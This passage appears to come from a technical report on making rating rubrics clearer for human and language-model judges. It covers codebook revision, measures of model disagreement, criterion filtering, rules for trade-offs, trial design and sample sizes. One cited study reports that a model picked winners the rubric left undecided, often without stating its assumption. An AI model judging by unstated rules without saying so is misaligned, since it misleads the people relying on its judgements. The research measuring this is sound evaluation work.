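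The researchers went back to the first codebook and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 utterances the experts had not seen. They measured disagreement about each utterance as the entropy of the six models' labels divided by its maximum, log₂ 6. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if they all choose different labels.

A label's score is the average score of the utterances that received it, weighted by how many models chose it for each one. If three models choose "giving hint" for an utterance that scores 0.39, and all six choose it for one that scores 0, the label's score is (3 × 0.39 + 6 × 0) ÷ 9, or 0.13. In the real data, "revoicing" scored 0.64, "restating" 0.60 and "feedback correct" 0.19. An organisation could rank the answers to a rubric question in the same way.

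The experts then helped to revise the codebook in three ways, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing most of the writing:

- **Editing:** The model proposed revisions based on the disputed utterances, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed them.
- **Answering questions:** The model wrote questions about the disputed distinctions, such as what separates one label from a similar one. The experts answered them without seeing the utterances.
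- **Labelling with reasons:** The experts labelled 120 disputed utterances and explained each choice, without seeing the models' answers. The model turned their explanations into rules.

To compare the results, the six models labelled 4,032 other utterances with each codebook. The table shows how often their combined labels matched the experts' consensus for the best version of each method.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
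|---|---|---|
| First codebook | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without experts | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled utterances and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| The experts' own codebook after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

The 300 hours are the experts' rough estimate for the whole project. For the ten labels with the most disagreement, labelling with reasons raised the F1 score from 0.30 to 0.57. The experts' final codebook reached 0.43.

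Revising the codebook without experts barely changed the results, with accuracy falling slightly and the F1 score rising slightly. In an earlier trial on 586 utterances, three automatic revision methods all lowered accuracy, from 55.0 percent to between 48.7 and 51.5 percent. The models' disagreement shows where a boundary is unclear, but not which side the experts would choose. A model asked to clarify the boundary has to guess, and experts who only edit its guesses may miss some mistakes.

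The time savings are less impressive than they look. The experts used the three methods after finishing their six months of work, so they already knew the distinctions they were explaining. A newcomer's three hours might produce much less. The experts also labelled the utterances last, after practising with the other methods, and their reasons affected 24 labels, compared with 12 for some versions of the other methods. The comparison with their final codebook covers only how well models apply it, and people might find that codebook easier to use than the one the model wrote.

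A rubric's owner could easily label examples with reasons too, by taking 20 conversations on which several models disagree about conciseness, rating each one and writing a sentence to explain the rating. A language model could then turn the explanations into rules for the owner to check. The owner should set aside other rated conversations to test the new question.

### Reducing disagreement without a right answer

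Some researchers try to repair a rule by getting models to agree about it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge whether chatbot replies followed each of 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. For a rule that replies should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of cases.

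They measure a rule's ambiguity in a given case by the entropy of the verdicts. With five models and a yes-or-no verdict, a split of four to one gives 0.72 bits and a split of three to two gives 0.97. The aim is to find the set of rules, C, that minimises:

max D(s) + λ · Ω(C)

The first term is the disagreement in the most disputed case, s. Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable rules, such as very long ones, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the easiest way to prevent disagreement might be to write an exception for every case.

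He and colleagues gave one model 12 different instructions for interpreting rules, borrowed from the methods courts use to read statutes. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, close to its text, and another was to read it broadly, according to its purpose. A second step rewrote the rule to bring the 12 verdicts closer together. They also left the rule unchanged and gave five models the same instruction for interpreting it. Both approaches made verdicts more consistent, although the best instruction depended on the rule.

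Carla reads "could have been shorter" narrowly, and Ana reads it broadly. Telling every model to use the same reading, whether narrow or broad, could make them agree. But the two instructions can produce opposite verdicts on the same text, so the entropy alone can't show which reading the owner wants.

*Agreement Without Alignment* is an example of this problem. Its method splits a rubric into small criteria and has five models apply them. An editor model then rewrites up to five of the most disputed criteria, using the items that divided the models and the reasons they gave. The editor can add examples on which all five models agreed, but it gets no information about what people would say. After the rewriting, the models agreed more with each other but not with human experts. This kind of rewriting can produce drafts for an organisation, but the rubric's owner still has to choose between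 them.

### Dropping questions that divide models

Instead of rewriting a disputed question, an organisation could remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this with large collections of automatically written criteria. They count the texts on which all the models gave the same answer to a criterion, and calculate:

(1 + texts with full agreement) ÷ (2 + all texts)

The strictest setting keeps a criterion only if its score is at least 0.80. If the models all agree on nine texts out of ten, the score is 10/12, or 0.83, and the criterion is kept. If they all agree on only seven, the score is 8/12, or 0.67, and the criterion is dropped. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator makes the method cautious when there is little evidence, so a criterion tested on only two texts scores 0.75 and is dropped even if the models all agree on both.

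On a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering raised agreement between the models' majority answer and the human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The models' answers did not change. Agreement rose because filtering removed harder criteria. Across individual criteria, this score had a correlation of only 0.127 with human agreement, so it was a poor guide to where the models judged as people did. The models also answered yes in 56 to 63 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for people, and filtering did not fully remove this difference. If all the models are too generous on a criterion, they will agree and filtering will keep it.

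Dropping criteria makes sense when there are hundreds of them and many overlap. Chen and colleagues kept 286 of 624 criteria for one set of financial tasks. But if a company has only nine questions and its customers complain about long replies, it can't drop conciseness just because models disagree about it. The method also needs at least three models. Agreement isn't enough to make a question useful, because models will all agree about a criterion that every text meets, even though that criterion can't distinguish good texts from bad ones. *From Structure to Validity* therefore also measures how much the scores vary from one text to another.

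### When the rubric gives no rule for weighing qualities

Models can also agree when the rubric is missing a rule. Suppose a model has to choose the better of two replies, one more complete and the other more concise. The rubric asks about both qualities but doesn't say which matters more. If every model favors the same quality anyway, they will all agree, and measuring their disagreement won't reveal the missing rule.

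Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested how often models do this. They gave six models the correct result of comparing two replies on each of five criteria. The instructions allowed the models to choose a reply only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each reply was better on at least one criterion, the models had to answer that the result was undetermined. The instructions also banned choosing a reply just because it won on more criteria.

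The models handled every simple case correctly. But on the 1,345 pairs where each reply was better on at least one criterion, they chose a winner between 9 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the replies to remove choices based on position. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same reply in both orders, that reply had won on more criteria. A panel of such models could look reliable while choosing replies this way, which the rubric forbids.

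These six models answered without reasoning first. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. A stronger model therefore helps when the rubric contains a rule, but it can't apply a rule that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, a more advanced model, read the full replies in 400 comparisons of this kind. It never chose a winner when the rule was explicit, but without a rule it chose a winner in 176 comparisons, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice.

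To check whether a rubric settles trade-offs between qualities, an organisation can write a few pairs of texts in which each text is better in a different way, and ask the model which part of the rubric decides between them. The prompt should let the model answer that the rubric doesn't decide. If the model often gives this answer, or relies on a rule that isn't in the rubric, the rubric's owner needs to add a rule, such as "a missing step is worse than an unnecessary sentence".

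Adding a rule settles more cases, but not always as people would. Pan and colleagues tested this on 30,425 comparisons of chatbots that people had rated on four criteria. When one chatbot was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, picking that chatbot disagreed with the person's overall choice 0.9 percent of the time. A rule that let one criterion count up to twice as much as another settled 756 more comparisons, with 3.9 percent disagreement. The rule's author can also get the weights wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the rubrics, the weights tended to favour the less necessary criteria.

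A good rule for weighing qualities still won't predict Ana's overall rating if the model rates those qualities differently than she does. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues predicted people's overall preferences from ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The predictions were wrong in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons when they used each person's own ratings, but in 28.8 percent when the same rule used the average ratings of three other people. Even if a rewritten question makes the model answer exactly as a typical judge would, the network still has to learn how Ana differs from that judge.

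## Checking that the new question is better

The model that helped to find the unclear question cannot show whether the new wording is better. It learned from how Ana, Ben and Carla answered the old conciseness question, and its only input for each conversation is the language model's answers. If the owner rewrites the question only for the human judges, the predictions will stay the same. Giving the language model the new wording too would change the predictions, but they would still predict how judges answer the old question.

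People's answers depend on the form they fill in. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language, then trained a separate BERT model on the labels from each version. The version affected both the labels and the models. An organisation that changes the question it asks people therefore has to collect new ratings and retrain its model on them before relying on the predictions again.

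If only the language model will answer the new question, the organisation doesn't need new ratings. It only has to check whether the network's error on conversations outside the training data is lower after retraining.

### Why agreement can rise anyway

A common way to check a revision is to ask the same people to annotate again. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a second round with the same experts, and more rounds if they still don't agree enough. It gives a kappa of 0.8 as the usual minimum. But agreement can rise even if the new wording has no effect.

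A second look at the answers may be enough to raise agreement, even without a better question. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people answered questions and then revised their own or each other's answers. Agreement rose on all three tasks, and on one of them alpha went from 0.685 to 0.731.

Choosing the most disputed texts has a larger effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 picked because one person's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. On the 250 texts, the correlation between the two people rose from at most 0.24 to 0.68, although the researchers reported no change to the rating instructions. Across all 1,000 texts, it had been 0.63 in the first round.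 So the second round mostly returned agreement on the disputed texts to its usual level, as tends to happen with texts chosen for their extreme scores.

Nakamura and colleagues had a more impressive result with one of their 14 political science tasks, after giving the codebook clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. But they had written the new codebook themselves and were relabeling the same texts, so memory of the first round may explain some of the increase. Their agreement with most of the recent language models, which had no such memory, also rose. This is better evidence for the new codebook, though more consistent labels from the researchers could explain part of that rise. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

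### Designing a fair trial

A fairer test compares the old and new questions at the same time:

1. Freeze both versions, the list of texts, the measures and the rule for choosing between the versions.
2. Use conversations that nobody looked at while revising the question.
3. Divide the judges at random into two groups, and give each group one version.
4. Rewrite one or two questions that the model did not flag, adding about as much explanation and as many examples. These are the controls.
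5. Have the owner rate the conversations without seeing the judges' ratings.
6. Compare the versions on agreement and, separately, on validity.

The judges need to be in separate groups because someone who has read a definition of padding can't forget it when answering the old question. People who attended the session about the old wording have the same problem, so it is best to leave them out. If that leaves too few judges, the organisation can divide the attendees equally between the groups, but the old question will then probably look clearer than it was.

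The controls are needed because extra explanation can change agreement even when the question wasn't chosen for being unclear. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* added context and three examples to a rubric for argumentative essays. GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose on all five criteria, while Llama 3.1's fell significantly on three.

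Suppose the share of pairs of judges who disagree falls from 30 to 20 percent on the conciseness question, and from 24 to 21 percent on a control question. About three of the ten points could be a general effect of adding explanation. If the control improves as much as conciseness does, the new wording may still be worth keeping, but the predictions didn't help to choose which question to rewrite. The control needs to start with a moderate amount of disagreement, because agreement can't increase on a question that all the judges already answer alike.

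For a question with one intended reading, validity is the share of ratings that match the owner's. The owner should rate each conversation by what the question is meant to measure, such as whether a beginner could do without a passage, because mechanically applying the new wording would make the new question look valid by definition. For a question about personal views, the owner's ratings can't show whether the judges' ratings are valid. The organisation could instead ask judges to cross out whatever they found unnecessary in a few conversations, and check whether their ratings match what they crossed out.

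### How many texts the trial needs

The number of texts depends mostly on how large an improvement the organisation wants to be able to detect. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pairs that disagree under the old and new questions, and n is the number of texts needed for each version if one pair of judges rates each text. The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

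| Disagreeing pairs, old question | Disagreeing pairs, new question | Texts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | About 60 |
| 30% | 15% | About 120 |
| 30% | 20% | About 290 |
| 30% | 25% | About 1,250 |

Detecting a fall from 30 to 20 percent therefore takes about 580 ratings per version, or 1,160 in all. With two groups of 12 judges, each judge would rate about 48 conversations, and both groups can rate the same ones.

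Even this may be too few. The formula assumes that every pair is independent, but Carla would be in 48 of the pairs, and if she read the question in an unusual way, that could affect all 48. Gan warns that this kind of clustering reduces the effective sample size. Using more judges, with fewer texts each, would help.

Simulation gives a better estimate of the power. The organisation can use the old model's predictions to generate artificial ratings for the old question, then generate a second set in which the judges' differences are smaller by the hoped-for amount. It compares the two sets as planned and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The share of runs that detect the improvement is the estimated power.

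The trial can also be smaller if it uses new texts on which the old model predicts disagreement. If 60 percent of pairs disagree on such texts and the new question reduces this to 40 percent, about 95 texts per version are enough. Choosing texts this way doesn't favour either version, as long as both groups rate the same ones. But the result applies only to texts of that kind, so it makes sense to add some random texts to check whether the new wording has created confusion elsewhere.

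### A trial with model judges

*Agreement Without Alignment*, by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim, reports the most relevant trial so far. They tested whether rewriting the parts of a rubric that language models disagree about makes the models agree more, and whether it also brings their judgments closer to people's.

The five judges on the panel were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They rated news summaries from SummEval, chatbot responses from HealthBench, and replies in conversations from USR. All three datasets already had human ratings. Han and Kim used a fifth of the texts to find the most disputed criteria and kept the rest for the trial. No source article or conversation appeared in both parts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 disputed criteria. As a control, it also rewrote 23 criteria drawn at random from those Han and Kim had not selected, following the same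 instructions and rule for adding examples.

The study fixed its hypotheses and measures in advance. A rise in alpha counted only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. The study took 129,770 requests to the models, and the ratings for the trial cost only about $237. The table shows all nine main comparisons.

| Effect of rewriting the disputed criteria | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
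|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among models, compared with the original | +0.069 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
| Alpha among models, compared with the control | +0.074 | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| Agreement with people, compared with the original | −0.007 | −0.023 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, rewriting clearly made the models agree more, and the control shows that choosing the disputed criteria mattered. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the criteria for an effect. The fall of 0.023 on HealthBench could be due to chance once we allow for the nine comparisons.

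The control also matched people's judgments slightly better than the targeted version did on all three datasets. None of the differences was statistically significant, but they give no reason to think that targeting disputed criteria improves validity.

Han and Kim attribute the SummEval result to the editor model's lack of human ratings. Without them, the model could settle on a consistent interpretation that the experts did not share. They suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, then using some human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

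Several factors may explain the weak results on the other datasets. For HealthBench, the model rewrote only five of 34 criteria, and these applied to 15 percent of the test items. None of the five gained an example, because no suitable pair was available. In USR, the models already agreed well on several qualities.

The panel's composition is another limitation. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, so the editor's wording may have suited them particularly well. The other two were small models. Each criterion was also rewritten only once, and a second attempt might have turned out differently. Finally, small changes may have gone undetected. For SummEval, the confidence interval for the change in agreement with the experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, which allows for a small loss or gain.

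The main limitation of Han and Kim's trial as a test of the suggestion in Appendix K is that it used observed disagreement among models rather than a model's predictions of disagreement among people. The people in these datasets also never saw the new wording. The trial therefore doesn't show whether rewriting a question predicted to divide human judges would help them agree.

An organisation that repeats this kind of trial should also vary the layout of the question. Presenting the original SummEval rubric as a list of criteria, without clarifying it, lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) separates checking whether a model gives the same labels when rerun with the same instructions from checking whether it keeps them when the structure or presentation of the task changes, and a model can pass the first check but fail the second.

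### When agreement rises for the wrong reason

Judges may agree more because they have all adopted the same wrong reading. For example, if the new question didn't mention background for beginners, Ana might start counting that background as padding and agree with Carla, which would improve agreement but make the owner's data worse.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between agreement and validity can be. The study compared five language models with three people who had rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

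| Quality | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up information | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The first column alone doesn't show this problem. The gap was smaller for the task's requirements, which raters can check against the text.

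Adding more models doesn't solve this, because averaging cancels out their random errors but not the errors they share. On acceptable language, one person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.43 with the average of the other two people's. A single model reached about 0.25, and the average of all five reached 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would have a lower correlation than the one person.

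Superficial features of a text can lead judges to make the same error. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch to investors for a company offering paid school tutoring in China. Model judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its professional formatting, but all of them missed that China had banned such businesses in 2021. When each judge had to recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9. Agreement fell because two of the three judges had caught a serious flaw, so a fall in agreement can be an improvement.

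Song and colleagues also found that much of the agreement between judges depended on their rubrics sharing a structure. When three judges each wrote their own rubric for texts by one of the models, their average correlation was 0.22. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to 0.54, although each judge still wrote its own criteria. They see this as a sign that agreement between judges is often an illusion, but judges with different rubrics are answering different questions, and a rubric is meant to get them to answer the same one. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate. Adding headings to a question might therefore increase agreement even if the definitions have no effect, which is another reason to give the control questions the same format.

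Judges can also disagree less simply because they use less of the scale. Suppose the old question produces equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, and two judges differ on 30 percent of texts. By chance they would differ on 75 percent, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.75, or 0.6, if all disagreements count equally. With the new question, the judges find the rules confusing and each choose 3 for 90 percent of texts and 2 for the rest, regardless of the text. They now differ on only 18 percent, which is what chance would produce, so alpha is 0. The share of disagreeing pairs has fallen even though the ratings are now useless, so it is important to report alpha and the spread of the ratings too.

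The models in Mukherjee and colleagues' study had a milder version of this problem, with scores that varied only 69 to 78 percent as much as an individual person's. Stretching the scores to match the human distribution barely changed how well they matched people's ratings, so a human-like spread doesn't make ratings valid either.

The third way is to define away a legitimate difference. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one meaning of a term that has several reasonable ones, bypassing the discussion people would normally have about it. They criticise attempts, such as He and colleagues', to refine a rule until models stop disagreeing about it. In their view, disagreement about whether a reply serves "humanity's benefit" reflects real moral differences, and agreement might be worse because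 it would falsely suggest a consensus.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and they accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. They are mainly concerned about choices that nobody can see or contest, so their argument is weaker when a rubric has a known owner who chooses a reading openly and can hear objections. It is still a good reason to check what the new ratings leave out. If the conciseness question tells everyone to imagine a beginner, judges who are experienced administrators will stop marking down long explanations. Agreement will rise, but the organisation will no longer learn that some of its customers find the chatbot tiresome. It could track this by asking a few judges how many replies were longer than they personally wanted.

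A rule for doubtful cases can have the same effect. Telling judges to answer "no padding" whenever they are unsure would make them agree more, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can make the results less valid. They suggest reporting a range instead. If 60 of 200 conversations clearly contain padding and another 20 could reasonably be judged either way, the share with padding is between 30 and 40 percent.

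### Keeping, reverting or repeating a revision

The owner should write down the rule for choosing between the versions before seeing any ratings. For a question with one intended reading, it could look like this:

| Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|
| Agreement rises more than for the controls, and validity holds up | Keep the new question |
| Agreement rises about as much for the controls, and validity holds up | Keep the new question, but don't credit the predictions for choosing it |
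| Validity rises, but agreement doesn't | Keep the new question, and ask the judges who still differ how they read it |
| Agreement rises, but validity falls | Revert, and find out which wrong reading the judges adopted |
| Neither changes | Revert to the shorter question, and look for another cause |
| The results are too uncertain to tell | Collect more ratings before deciding |

"Holds up" needs a numeric definition. The owner might accept a new question only if the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than five percentage points in the share of ratings that match the owner's. If about 70 percent of ratings match under both versions, 580 ratings per version give an interval of roughly five points either side of the measured difference, which is barely precise enough. With 200 ratings per version, the interval is about nine points either side, and a trial could easily miss a harmful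 change.

For a question about personal views, the owner should keep the new wording if the judges' explanations show that they are now all rating the same thing, even if their ratings differ as much as before. If agreement rises a lot, the owner should check whether the new wording has pushed judges towards one answer.

Every new draft needs new texts, because the owner will have learned from the ones in the last trial. Each extra draft also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. A useless draft has about a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better than the old question, so with five useless drafts, the chance that at least one does is about 12 percent. Testing the final draft once more on fresh texts reduces this risk.

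*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* suggests that two rounds are usually enough. Nakamura and colleagues advise continuing until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. The first recommendation helps in planning the number of rounds, and the second in deciding when to stop. If the judges are still split over the same kind of conversation after a second careful revision, and each can give a good reason, it makes more sense to record the split than to write a third version.

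Once the owner has settled on a question, the trial ratings can serve as the first part of the new training data. Each of the 12 judges who used the new wording has already rated about 48 conversations, more than the average judge in the LLM-Rubric dataset did. The other 12 judges still have to rate some conversations with the new question. Their old ratings can stay in the data as answers to a separate question.
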